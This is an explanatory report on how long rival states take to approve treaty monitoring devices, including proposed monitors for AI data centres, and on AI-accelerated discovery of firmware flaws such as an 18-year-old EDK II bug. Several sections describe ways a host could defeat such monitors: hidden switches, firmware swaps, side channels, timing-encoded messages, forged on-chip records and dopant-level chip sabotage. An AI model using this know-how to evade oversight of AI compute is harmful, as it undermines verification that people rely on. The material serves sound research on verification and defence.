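# Slow certification of treaty monitoring equipment and AI-accelerated attacks on hardware and firmware

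## What a monitoring device is and why two rivals must both trust it

A treaty monitoring device is equipment that a state lets into its own facilities so that another state, or an international agency, can check whether it is keeping an agreement. Seals, cameras and radiation detectors do this at nuclear sites, and researchers have proposed comparable equipment for the data centres that train and run AI systems. The parties have to agree on what a device should do, inspect its design, look for ways to defeat it, and install it. This approval cycle takes years, and the device may then stay in place for years more. Meanwhile, AI is cutting the time an attacker needs to find flaws in the device's software, and perhaps in its chips. This raises the question of whether a device that took so long to approve can still deserve trust in its last year of service.

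### The host and the monitoring party

The host is the party whose facility is monitored, and the monitoring party relies on the device to learn whether the host complies. In a treaty between two nuclear powers, each state is normally both, inspecting the other's sites and opening its own. Brotz explains this arrangement in *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems* (2019), drawing on the experience of Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Under safeguards on civilian nuclear material, the monitoring party is instead a central body, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the states are only hosts.

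The host worries that the device will reveal secrets the host never agreed to share, while the monitoring party worries that the device will report compliance when there is none.

Around 2001, the United States was paying for a facility at Mayak, in Russia, to store up to 50 tons of plutonium from dismantled Russian weapons. The United States wanted evidence that the material really came from weapons, but Russia could not let American inspectors see classified measurements. *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control* (Kouzes and Fuller, 2001) describes the remedy that designers had in mind for such cases, an "information barrier" of technology and procedures that keeps the raw data inside the machine and releases only a simple result such as pass or fail.

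The barrier eases the host's problem but makes the monitoring party's worse, because an inspector who sees only a pass has to trust everything that produced it. For sensitive items, Kouzes and Fuller expected the host to supply the machine. They warn of a "hidden switch", a covert feature that makes the machine pass an item it ought to reject. Ordinary tests with known radiation sources can show that a machine is broken or badly designed, but they may never find a feature that stays inactive until a particular trigger occurs.

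Much depends on who handles the device last. Brotz counts even off-the-shelf equipment as the host's if the host was the last party to have sole control of it, and Kouzes and Fuller accept that the monitoring party never gets the last private inspection before a classified measurement. To compensate, they propose random selection. The parties build many copies, and the monitoring party picks some to use and others to take home and dismantle. A host that has tampered with a component therefore risks its rival taking that one home. Kouzes and Fuller think this may be the most powerful tool available, although it uses up spares and so requires a large initial order.

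### Certification and authentication

Brotz defines certification as the process by which the host gains confidence that equipment is safe to use in its facility and will not reveal sensitive information outside the agreement. Authentication is the process by which the monitoring party gains confidence that the equipment gives correct and complete data and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance.

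Brotz reduces both to one test, that the device must show "the agreed functionality" and have "no additional functionality". The second part is much harder to show. Trying out a detector is enough to show that it detects, but showing that it does nothing else requires accounting for everything it could do.

Brotz's method begins with a list of requirements that all parties have accepted. If the list is specific and complete, the agreement forbids any function that is not on it. Inspectors then check each stage of the design against the one before it: the circuit diagram against the requirements, the list of electrical connections against the diagram, the board layout against the connections, and the finished board against the layout. Each stage that passes becomes the trusted reference for the next. Inspectors check the software the same way, from requirements to source code to the compiled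 program.

These comparisons can be exact or functional. In an exact comparison, inspectors check a program in the device against a trusted "golden copy", and a difference of a single bit is a failure. This leaves very little doubt. Inspectors use a functional comparison when no trusted copy exists yet. They have to work out what a design does and compare that with what it should do, which leaves more doubt. Brotz wrote in 2019 that many of the tools for functional comparisons were still research projects or did not exist.

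An exact comparison proves that the program in the device is the one both parties approved, but not that the approved program was free of flaws. Any flaw the reviewers missed is in the golden copy and in every device that matches it, which matters when devices stay in service a long time.

The usual defence is to keep the device simple. *Authentication Procedures* (Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues, 2001), the work of a group of US laboratory experts, recommends little or no operating system, no surplus functions, and hardware that is easy to examine physically. The experts would sometimes choose an older processor over a faster one because the older one has fewer features to explain. Even so, they expect the cost and time of authentication to rise ever more steeply as the parties demand more confidence, and they consider complete confidence unattainable.

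The IAEA uses the word "authentication" more narrowly. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) applies the term to measures that assure the agency that information is genuine and comes from a particular piece of equipment. The agency or outside experts review the security of the equipment itself in a separate "vulnerability assessment". American usage, which Brotz follows, covers the machine as well as the data. The difference matters because a digital signature can show which instrument sent a reading and that nobody changed it on the way, but an instrument altered before the measurement will still put a valid signature on a false reading.

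### The adversary that designers assume

How thorough these checks need to be depends on the opponent. *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment* (Tolk and Zendel, 2009), a set of slides from Sandia and the IAEA, advises designers and reviewers of safeguards equipment to assume a "National Level Threat". The slides discuss equipment that the IAEA shares with a state or a plant operator. Sharing saves money and reduces workers' exposure to radiation, but it puts the instrument close to the party it is monitoring.

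This adversary knows everything about the system except the passwords and secret cryptographic keys. It can probably get a copy of the system on which to develop and rehearse its tampering. It has a nation's computing power and experts in cryptography and in breaking into systems. It may also know of unpublished operating-system flaws that commercial security software does not yet address.

It also has factories that can produce an exact counterfeit of any enclosure it damages while tampering. It has complete physical access to everything outside the sealed enclosures, including signal cables. It can measure the equipment's electromagnetic emissions and bring in shielding or purpose-built radiation sources to distort a reading. It has plenty of time on site to see how the equipment behaves under conditions it chooses.

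That leaves the defender with only keys that the adversary does not have and enclosures that it cannot open without leaving a trace. If the adversary has a spare copy of the device, it can start work the day it obtains that copy, which may be well before the first device goes into service, and continue until the last device of that design is removed.

Tolk and Zendel do not mean this as an accusation, but they report that partners in such arrangements grow frustrated and ask why the agency does not trust them. They reply that the trust these partners want would often let partners alter the equipment or the data, and that without a directive from the IAEA's Director General, the agency has to regard a partner as a potential adversary. They also say that, without adequate protections, "I don't know" is the only valid answer when people ask whether anyone has ever tampered with IAEA equipment.

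### Firmware, side-channel and physical attacks

An adversary of this kind can attack a device in several ways, which call for different defences.

Firmware is the built-in software that starts a device and runs its hardware. A firmware attack replaces that software or exploits a flaw in it. For example, between two inspections someone could swap the program in a radiation monitor for one that always shows a pass. Kouzes and Fuller say the monitoring party must rule out such a swap before it uses a machine again. Comparing the program with the golden copy would expose the swap, but not an intruder who left the approved program in place and exploited a flaw in it.

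A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or radio emission, that reveals what a device is processing. In Tolk and Zendel's example, an adversary uses a device's electromagnetic emissions to learn when it is taking a triggered measurement. A host could then work out what does and does not trigger a measurement. Side channels also threaten the host, because a monitoring party could use one to read secrets that the device was supposed to withhold.

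A physical attack opens, alters or replaces the hardware. In a simple example, an adversary breaks into the device's enclosure, changes something inside, and replaces the enclosure with a perfect counterfeit. Seals with features that are hard to copy are meant to prevent this.

### Why commercial security falls short

Commercial chips would be a convenient basis for monitoring devices because they already contain strong protections, but most of these protections are designed for a milder threat than such devices would face. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes what Nvidia designed one of its main AI chips to withstand. The chip's confidential computing feature lets a customer process private data on a rented machine without exposing the data to the machine's owner. It covers software attacks and "basic physical attacks", such as a probe on the wiring between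 components, but leaves "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope.

Trusting the chip also requires trusting its maker. Nvidia writes and signs the firmware, burns a secret identity key into each chip, and runs the authority that vouches for the result. A bank renting computers may accept that, but a rival government has less reason to, because Nvidia is an American company.

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly protected users against outsiders, but under a treaty the user holding the chip may be the attacker. They conclude that researchers must retest existing security components before anyone uses them for monitoring. Confidential computing is already designed to guard against the machine's owner, but not an owner with a state's budget, many spare units and years to spend. Its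 protections have weaknesses even against less capable attackers. Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses* (2025) reports that Daniel Genkin's research revealed major hardware vulnerabilities in this type of technology, which Nvidia, AMD and Intel all sell.

### What an AI agreement might limit, and which devices would check it

No treaty yet limits AI development the way arms control treaties limit warheads, but the proposals are detailed enough to show what monitoring would involve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists rules that states might adopt. States could require tests for dangerous capabilities before anyone deploys a powerful model widely, or stop work on a model while its risks are unmanageable. They could also restrict models built for military purposes, or make developers disclose how much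 computation they used for training.

Many proposals use a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes this as an amount of computation above which a violation becomes possible, often counted in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations a chip performs. Inspectors would have to account for every collection of AI chips large enough to cross the threshold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives the typical task of confirming that nobody is running a new training job above some threshold without international approval.

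Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing, which is the reason for putting monitoring devices inside. Baker and colleagues observe that treaty rules differ less than they seem to, because checking almost any of them means identifying which models, data and code the chips have been running.

| Kind of device | What it would do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
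| Network tap | Copy the traffic on a data centre's cables and record or fingerprint it | The host smuggles results past it, or it leaks the host's models and data |
| On-chip mechanism | Measure and sign a record of the chip's own activity | The host forges the record, or a supplier has hidden something in the chip |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Show whether anyone has opened the equipment inside | The host opens it and hides the traces |
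| Secure room for re-running computations | Repeat a sample of declared work and compare the results | It gives a false match, or exposes the work it repeats |

A network tap is the closest AI counterpart to the instruments at a nuclear site. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The tap turns the traffic into hashes, short cryptographic fingerprints that change if the data change, and sends only those to the monitoring party. The host keeps the original data. If the monitoring party later challenges a record, the host must produce data that match the fingerprint, so it cannot alter its records undetected.

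The two earlier concerns apply here almost unchanged. The host must not be able to hide significant amounts of information in the traffic, and the monitoring party must not be able to extract the host's proprietary information through the device. Side channels could allow either. For instance, a sender can encode a message in the timing of packets whose contents look innocent, so the device would also retime the traffic and rewrite parts of it that could carry hidden data. Cankaya and colleagues' design never requires both parties to trust the same processor.

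**On-chip mechanisms** use functions inside the AI chip. In one version that O'Gara and colleagues describe, a meter counts a measure of activity, such as clock cycles, and the chip signs the count with a private key that its owner cannot read. A monitoring party with the matching public key can check that the count came from that chip. According to Baker and colleagues, this approach could give the clearest view of what chips are doing, but it also raises severe security problems, because a state would have to trust chips from suppliers it may have good reason to suspect.

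O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-evident if an inspector can notice an attack quickly and cheaply, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could carry one out. Tamper-respondent equipment reacts to an intrusion, for example by erasing its keys. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the protected boundary could enclose one chip, a tray of chips or a whole rack. It suggests that tamper-evident enclosures may be faster and simpler to build, since they probably need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. It also suggests that they suit cases where inspectors can visit and misuse need not be stopped immediately. They fit an opponent that will spend heavily on cheating but badly wants to avoid being caught. If a state no longer minds being caught, evidence of tampering comes too late to prevent the cheating.

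A fingerprint or a power reading shows little until someone compares it with a computation. Baker and colleagues therefore propose small computing clusters that both parties can physically secure, where the host's declared work runs again and the parties check that the results match. The host's models and data have to enter the cluster, so its computers and outgoing connections are as sensitive as any instrument on the data centre floor.

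Cameras, power meters and human inspectors would supplement these. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven of them, tamper-proof cameras in five, and on-chip and off-chip verification devices in four each.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists on-chip metering and other mechanisms most needed for treaty verification as being at the research stage. A first prototype may come quickly, since Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration tap to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. But approval in Brotz's scheme starts from requirements that all parties have accepted, and so far there are only proposals for AI.

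## How long approval takes, and which steps take the time

No AI monitor has yet been through an approval cycle, so evidence on how long one takes has to come from nuclear safeguards and arms control. When people in those fields say that a device took years, they may be counting some or all of the time negotiators spent agreeing on what it may do, engineers spent designing and building it, and reviewers spent deciding whether to trust it, as well as its years in service. Many published figures cover only one or two of these periods, so two estimates for the same kind of device can differ widely and both be correct.

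### From requirements to disposal

In *Cybersecurity for Safeguards* (2017), Haddal, DeLand and colleagues examined how an adversary could access IAEA equipment at each stage of its life. Like Brotz, they worked at Sandia.

The cycle starts with requirements, which designers usually write as a list of what the instrument should do. Haddal and colleagues want the list to include what it must be unable to do, and they expect designers to need security experts for that part. Features switched off in software are a typical problem, because software can switch them on again, perhaps without the user knowing. They want reviewers to question every Bluetooth radio and USB port before anyone builds the instrument.

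Manufacturers often adapt an earlier system and add commercial parts. This saves engineering time but can give reviewers extra functions to examine that nobody asked for. Outside suppliers make some of the components, and manufacturers tend to choose parts for convenience and price unless the contract sets stricter requirements.

The next stages overlap. The IAEA tests prototypes at working nuclear facilities to see whether inspectors can use them and whether they interfere with the operator's work. As the design settles, an independent team carries out a vulnerability review. Governments help develop safeguards equipment through national support programmes, and the reviewers must come from a different programme than the developers. Haddal and colleagues recommend another review after any later modification.

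Authorization is the IAEA's formal decision that an instrument is fit for safeguards use. Before authorizing an instrument, the agency must confirm that it meets its users' requirements, assess its security and reliability, and deal with manuals and training. According to Haddal and colleagues, a new instrument often takes several years to reach authorization.

The IAEA also runs each system at its headquarters before installing it. For equipment that works unattended, this test typically lasts 90 days, the usual gap between inspectors' visits, and the system must run throughout without a failure. The test is good at exposing faulty components and wrong settings but less good at exposing sabotage, since a compromised device could work perfectly for 90 days. The headquarters test is the only stage for which Haddal and colleagues give a typical length, and 90 days is a small part of the several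 years approval takes. Most of the delay must therefore come earlier, in building, field-testing and reviewing the instrument.

Delivery is short but risky because shippers and customs officers handle the equipment. Use is riskier than in most industries because the IAEA leaves its instruments in plants run by the people it is checking, while an ordinary company keeps its equipment on its own premises. An adversary could still study a retired instrument's seals and settings, or learn from it whether anyone noticed an earlier attack. Haddal and colleagues would keep the instrument in custody until it is destroyed.

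They conclude that the path from requirements to use is too long to keep pace with industry. As a result, equipment designed today may lack the security it will need in five to ten years.

### Why a design takes longer to check than a copy

Brotz's distinction between exact and functional comparison helps explain why review is slow. Exact comparison is quick because inspectors can compare hashes instead of whole programs, and they can repeat the check whenever they use the device. But it requires a trusted copy, which somebody must first establish through a functional comparison of the design with what the parties agreed.

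Brotz lists eight functional comparisons that reviewers may need to make. Five cover the steps from requirements to compiled software and finished circuit boards. The other three are for field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. Reviewers check the code describing the circuit against the requirements, the resulting list of connections against that code, and the file loaded into the chip against that list.

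Each comparison needs its own tools and procedures. Where no tool exists, the parties have to create one or adapt one from another field before they can inspect anything. That part of the review becomes a research project, so nobody can confidently predict when it will finish.

The results are also less certain, because two compilers, or one compiler with different settings, can turn the same source code into different programs that do the same job. A difference between two programs therefore does not prove tampering, and reviewers have to work out what the compiled program does.

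Brotz suggests measuring how well a comparison method works with two rates:

- Sensitivity = matching designs that the method accepts ÷ all matching designs tested
- Specificity = altered designs that the method rejects ÷ all altered designs tested

To measure specificity for a circuit board, for example, testers could take a trusted list of connections, add or remove parts of the circuit, lay out the altered board, and check whether the method detects the changes. If specificity is low, altered devices would get through. Low sensitivity would hold up honest devices. Even a high specificity only applies to the kinds of alteration the testers thought of, and a state that wanted to hide a switch would look for a kind they hadn't.

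Another weakness of Brotz's chain of checks is that each check relies on the one before it. Suppose seven comparisons each catch 99 of every 100 alterations and the eighth catches 80. An adversary who knows this will target the eighth and get through one time in five. Later checks will then confirm the altered design unless reviewers go back to the original requirements. Reviewers therefore cannot save much time by being thorough at most stages and quick at one.

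Brotz proposes that the parties check each stage of the design as it proceeds. If one party instead built the whole system and then presented it for approval, the inspections would probably be harder and their results less certain. But early checking requires rivals to agree on access and methods before there is a finished product to look at, which moves some of the time from review to negotiation.

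Advanced chips are harder still to check, because even the exact comparison fails. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report led from Oxford, that nobody knows how to image the tens of billions of transistors in a leading chip without destroying it. Nobody can prove that two such chips are identical either, so a clean result for a dismantled chip does not clear the one left in service. Random selection, which Kouzes and Fuller favoured for nuclear instruments, still helps if a cheat would have to alter many chips, but much less if altering one is enough. Harack and colleagues note that inspectors can reliably image simpler, single-layer chips with larger features, which is one reason to build monitors from older technology.

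*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives an example of the sabotage reviewers could have to detect. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that give silicon its electrical properties. They added no circuits and left the layout unchanged, so the alteration was almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope.

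### Dated cases from the IAEA

The IAEA's *D&IS Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023*, a planning document from January 2022, gives enough dates to time a few instruments.

One is a new viewer for checking spent nuclear fuel. Used fuel in a storage pond gives off a faint glow called Cerenkov light, which inspectors look for to confirm that the fuel is there. The viewer began with a public technology contest in 2016, and the IAEA validated its design in 2020 or 2021. By January 2022 the agency had authorized the viewer, had five pre-production units in the field, and planned to start large-scale production that year, about six years after the contest. About four or five of those years passed before the agency had validated the design, so engineering and testing probably took much longer than the final paperwork.

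The agency also authorized three handheld instruments for identifying chemicals in 2020 and 2021, six or seven years after it picked them as candidates at a 2014 workshop. Because the agency had already identified the instruments by then, the delay is less likely to be explained by the time needed to invent them. The agency does not say how much of the time it spent on review and how much it spent waiting for money or staff.

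Both cases ended in success, and looking only at finished cases can make the process seem quicker than it is. A scanner for containers of nuclear waste reached the IAEA in 2016–2017 and still had no authorization in January 2022. The agency had shipped it to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US for improvements, and it still had to return for testing and authorization. The IAEA also selects technologies before the process starts. Over five years, its technology scouts identified more than 400 and took only about 5% of them forward.

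Approving a product for a new setting can take additional time even when the product stays much the same. The IAEA finished the core of its new surveillance review software in May 2021 and authorized it for use at headquarters. Inspectors also wanted to use it on portable computers in the field. That required extra features, more tests and a separate authorization, which the agency planned to seek after field tests in the third quarter of 2022.

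Acting on a vulnerability review can take longer than the review itself. In 2020, outside experts finished assessing a feature of the IAEA's surveillance cameras that monitors the cables of older analogue cameras for interference. As of January 2022, the agency had not yet evaluated the results. It expected to have software that let inspectors routinely check the cable data by mid-2023, about three years after the assessment.

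The same cameras, part of the Next Generation Surveillance System, give a sense of how long equipment stays in service. Inspectors were still learning to install them in early 2022. By then the IAEA was already drafting requirements for a successor, which it planned to introduce after 2028. If the agency keeps to that plan, the replacement will arrive more than six years after the first requirements, and the existing cameras will have to stay secure until then.

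These cases are an imperfect guide to an AI treaty. The pandemic caused some of the delay by closing laboratories and keeping staff in quarantine. Money was also short, with €69.1 million of the IAEA's verification work unfunded for 2022–2023. A well-funded emergency programme could probably go faster. But the six or seven years include little negotiation, because the IAEA largely sets the requirements for its own instruments. Under a treaty between two powers, each would have to agree on every circuit with a rival that would inspect the same device for hidden functions.

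### Attempts to standardize the review

Arms control specialists have tried to save time by agreeing on a review method in advance. An obvious model was the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of computer equipment. Evaluators assign a product an Evaluation Assurance Level, and a higher level means they examined more of the product, in more depth and with more rigour.

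*Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* (Benz, Tolk and MacDougall, 2017) describes how a joint task force of the US energy and defence departments began in the early 2000s to explore turning the Common Criteria's assurance levels into "Authentication Assurance Levels" for arms control equipment. Benz and colleagues consider the goals of IT security evaluation and arms control authentication nearly identical, since both aim to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data by examining hardware, software and the place where the equipment will operate.

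Negotiators could write a level into a treaty and leave the details to evaluators, instead of arguing over how much checking is enough for each device. But progress was slow. In 2017, more than fifteen years after the task force first met, Benz and colleagues were still exploring how to extend its work. A level also describes only how hard the evaluators looked for flaws and doesn't show that none remain. Even with a shared scale, rival states would still have to agree on whose evaluators to believe.

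In a simpler effort, US laboratory experts drew up a checklist in the 2016 fiscal year as a first step towards a repeatable way of certifying and authenticating monitoring equipment. *Authentication and Certification Approach* (Warner, Tanner and colleagues, 2017) describes its first trial, on a fairly simple handheld radiation detector. The team began with non-destructive tests, hoping to establish a laboratory baseline that inspectors could use to check copies in the field, and left more intrusive tests for later. A network tap that processes a data centre's traffic at full speed would be much harder to test.

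Benz and Tolk (2018), in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment*, say that the whole research effort has taken 30 years and that satisfying both sides at once remains difficult, especially when equipment contains programmable parts. They propose dividing a device into modules, so that one party can supply the module it cares about most while the other party can still trust it. Cankaya judges the record more harshly, saying that three decades of attempts to build electronics both sides could trust failed for anything more complex than extremely minimal custom chips.

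Experts still lacked a settled method of joint approval in 2018, so the parties to an AI agreement might have to develop the method and the device together. The thirty years of work don't show how long it takes to approve one device, though. Much of that work was preparation for treaties that nobody had signed, so researchers had no deadline and no host waiting for equipment.

### Estimates for AI monitors

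Most estimates for AI monitors are shorter than this history would suggest, largely because their authors assume that governments will be in a hurry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the most detailed set, rating how feasible each mechanism is and estimating how long it would take to design and put in place.

| Mechanism | Feasibility | Time |
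|---|---|---|
| Sensors that record chips' power draw or network traffic | High | 1–3 years |
| Tamper-evident seals or packaging for chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Operating licences enforced by firmware on existing chips | Medium | 1–3 years |
| Secure processor and protective enclosure added to AI chips | Medium | 2–5 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre for re-running declared work | Medium | 1–6 years |

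A "high" rating means Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical hurdle. "Medium" means the mechanism needs some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. They assume the world's major powers have political will similar to that of the United States after the September 11 attacks. Under that assumption, negotiation takes very little time, and technical research accounts for most of the total. They call these assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the figures.

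Producing the equipment is part of the delay. Scher and Thiergart think there were probably a few million high-performance AI chips in the world when they wrote, so making enough sensors could take many months to a couple of years. Adding a secure processor beside existing chips might take one to two years of development and another year for production and installation. New AI chips would take longer to have an effect, because they would need more than a year to make up a large share of the world's computing power.

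These estimates include only part of the time needed for joint approval. For new chips that report their own location, Scher and Thiergart allow at least two years, including extensive testing and time for each side to satisfy itself that nobody has planted a backdoor. For the mutually trusted data centre, they say it is unclear what would give both sides confidence in the hardware, and that building that confidence might take years of collaboration. This is partly why the estimate ranges from one to six years. For the shortest timelines, they suggest that governments could accept existing chips and rely on other precautions, such as limiting how much information can leave the building and employing on-site staff who have little outside contact.

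Two years after those estimates, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still placed on-chip metering at the research stage. This is weak evidence against Scher and Thiergart's estimates, because they assumed an effort that governments have not made. But it does mean that little of the work has been done.

Harack and colleagues believe that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres "within a few years" if they made a serious effort. In their summary of which agreements are verifiable, they rate such rules as unverifiable today and verifiable after five years of serious effort. They expect new on-chip mechanisms to take several years to spread through the world's stock of chips. Devices outside the chip, such as equipment on network cables, might take "as little as several months" to design, build and deploy.

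That last figure, several months, is far below anything in the IAEA's record. Harack and colleagues want both sides to verify these devices, either by testing finished units without damaging them or by making the chips together in an older factory, but they give no separate time for this step. They also say that the difficulty, cost and time of deploying the network scheme at scale remain open questions. The several months are best read as engineering time for a narrow device under favourable conditions. The five-year figure is a better guide to the whole system because it allows for a jointly verified data centre as well as the devices.

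Cankaya sets the shortest time, but as a design requirement. A verification system should take "weeks or months, not years" to deploy. Deployment therefore cannot wait for new AI chips or depend on unvalidated technology, and factories must already be able to supply the parts in quantity.

It also leads Cankaya to avoid the slowest part of joint approval, since the two sides would never have to trust the same digital chip. Each would build its own small trusted computing base (the parts that must work correctly for its security to hold), and the system would release a result only if both sides' machines agreed. Both sides would still inspect the parts that direct the data, such as optical splitters, which copy a signal by joining strands of glass. A splitter contains no software or logic, so inspectors can check it under a microscope. If they need to take one apart, they can replace it and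 send the original to a laboratory.

This saves time because it replaces a functional comparison of a complex chip with a physical inspection of simple parts. Some review is still needed, because each side has to trust its own electronics, and Cankaya says that national security agencies take years to secure the supply chain for some of the processors. Some parts are also missing. The network tap needs a traffic-cleaning device, and nobody has yet built one with its logic fixed in an FPGA, which Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably require. The two sides would also have to test the system to learn what its ordinary false alarms look like, and agree on how to investigate any other alarms.

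Cankaya describes the system as already running and leaves secure installation for later work. Installing equipment that both sides had approved beforehand might take only weeks or months, but Cankaya does not estimate how long that approval would take.

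## How far AI has sped up the discovery of firmware, side-channel and physical flaws

An adversary can look for flaws in a monitoring device throughout its approval and its years in service. AI has made that search much faster for firmware. There is less evidence that it has done so for side channels, and almost none for physical attacks. This is partly because firmware is text, which a language model can read in large quantities. A side-channel attack requires measurements from a working device, and most physical attacks require tools and access to the device.

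### A firmware flaw that reviewers missed for 18 years

When a server starts, its firmware runs first and then loads the operating system. Most hardware makers build this firmware from EDK II, open-source code maintained by the TianoCore project. In 2026, AI models at Google and Anthropic independently found a critical flaw in EDK II, now catalogued as CVE-2026-97631.

The flaw is in the code that lets a computer load its operating system over a network instead of from its own disk, as companies often do when setting up many servers at once. The firmware copies incoming error messages into a fixed-size space but gets the length wrong, so an oversized message overwrites neighbouring memory. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), the faulty calculation goes back to April 2008. Early reports dated the flaw to November 2010, when the same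 code was added to the part of EDK II that handles IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

Many people had a chance to notice the flaw. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware*, writes that maintainers revised the code four times, security auditors reviewed it, and several projects tested it by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for crashes. Researchers who made what they called a "cursory inspection" of the same networking package also missed it, though they reported nine other flaws, most of them in the IPv6 code, in a January 2024 advisory published by Openwall (2024).

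Neglect may explain some of this. The package had lacked a designated maintainer since mid-2023, and in February 2026 TianoCore ranked it first among its unmaintained packages needing attention. Rival governments would presumably examine a treaty device more carefully. But the flaw was already 15 years old when the package lost its maintainer, so neglect cannot be the whole explanation.

Google's firmware security team found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on the company's Gemini models. The system cross-checks possible flaws, discards duplicates and tests whether an attacker could reach the faulty code before an engineer sees the result. The engineers then built a working attack in the laboratory against Secure Boot, a feature meant to let a computer start only software with an approved signature. Their test machine started an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot still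 switched on.

*Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company found the flaw with an unreleased research model, in work that began in early September. The model had only the code, with no crash records or testing tools to guide it, and examined what would happen if an error message were abnormally long. It also wrote a fix, tests for the fix, versions for older releases and rules for detecting attacks. Anthropic's researchers reproduced the flaw in a laboratory and checked the fix before sending it to the maintainers.

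Google's work is better evidence of how much damage the flaw could do, and Anthropic's of how little help a model now needs to find one. Faisal says the two discoveries came within weeks of each other, but the dates in The Hacker News are about four months apart. Anthropic concludes that others with similar tools could have found the flaw too. That seems right, although one shared discovery does not show how often two searches find the same flaw. The companies would have to compare their full lists of flaws to estimate that.

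### What an attacker would still need

The attack requires no password, but the attacker must reach the machine over the local network while it is starting up from that network, which takes between a few seconds and a few minutes. Machines that start from their own disks or are already running are not exposed in this way. An oversized message is certain to crash the start-up, but to run code the attacker must also know which firmware build the target uses. Harper (2026), in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat*, adds that the attack must be tuned to the particular hardware and probably requires some inside knowledge.

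These obstacles hinder a remote criminal, but a treaty host would already have overcome most of them. The host runs the local network, can cut the power to make a device restart, and may have a spare copy of the device on which to identify the build and practise.

The host would still need the device to start from the network, and a careful designer could prevent that. US laboratory experts advised in 2001 that monitoring equipment should have no surplus functions. A device without network start-up would have been safe from this flaw even before anyone knew of it. If the designers had kept the feature, the flaw would have been in the golden copy too.

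### The slow rollout of the fix

Google and Anthropic had planned to disclose the flaw in January 2027. But in September, the firmware supplier AMI publicly posted a proposed change to EDK II that described the flaw and included code to fix it. Slashdot's *Code-Execution Flaw In UEFI Firmware Threatens Most Servers On Planet Earth* (2026) quotes Dan Goodin of Ars Technica as saying that skilled hackers could easily work out from the public fix how to build an attack. TianoCore merged a fix on October 15 and published an advisory on October 22, rating the flaw 9.5 out of 10 for severity.

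This corrected only the shared code. Each manufacturer then had to build, test and release new firmware for its own models, and owners had to install it and restart their machines. ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) shows that progress was uneven in early December.

| Supplier | State of the fix in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (Project Mu, its own version of EDK II) | Fixed on October 26 |
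| Amazon Linux 2 | Fixed on October 30 |
| HPE | Fixed firmware for several server lines, built on November 11–13 |
| Supermicro | Fixes come model by model, and for many older boards only on request |
| AMD | Refers customers to whoever made their hardware |
| Debian and Ubuntu | Stable releases unfixed or awaiting evaluation |

The entries for Linux systems concern firmware for virtual machines. Updating it does nothing for the physical server underneath.

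Anthropic estimates that critical fixes of this kind take 6 to 12 months or more to reach machines in use. If that period starts with the October advisory, many servers would get their fixes between April and October 2027, and some later. Supermicro's handling of older boards is a bad sign for equipment that must stay in service for a decade.

The delay seems to have done little harm so far. ThreatRoundup reported no known real attacks as of December 2, although three public code repositories reportedly contained attack code. It warns that such code is often fake and sometimes infects the computers of researchers who try it.

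### How many flaws AI is finding

The EDK II case involved only one flaw, but Anthropic (2026) keeps a public tally of the security flaws that its Claude models have found in open-source software since November 2025. By November 2, 2026, the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, or 94%.

The 94% cannot be assumed to hold for the whole list. The firms had reviewed only about one in six of the possible flaws, and those may not be typical because Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones for reporting. The confirmed total also includes some flaws that other people had already reported and some that the software's maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can rarely reach the code. Even so, several thousand confirmed flaws in a year is a lot for one company's programme. The total would be higher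 if people could check the results faster, and Anthropic says that human review now limits the pace.

Repair is slower still. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of 680 projects, sending 3,225 of them directly, without outside review. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the reports, but Anthropic knew of only 629 fixes, about 12% of the total. That share should rise, since some reports were recent. However, a flaw counts as fixed once the maintainers release a correction, even if no one has installed it.

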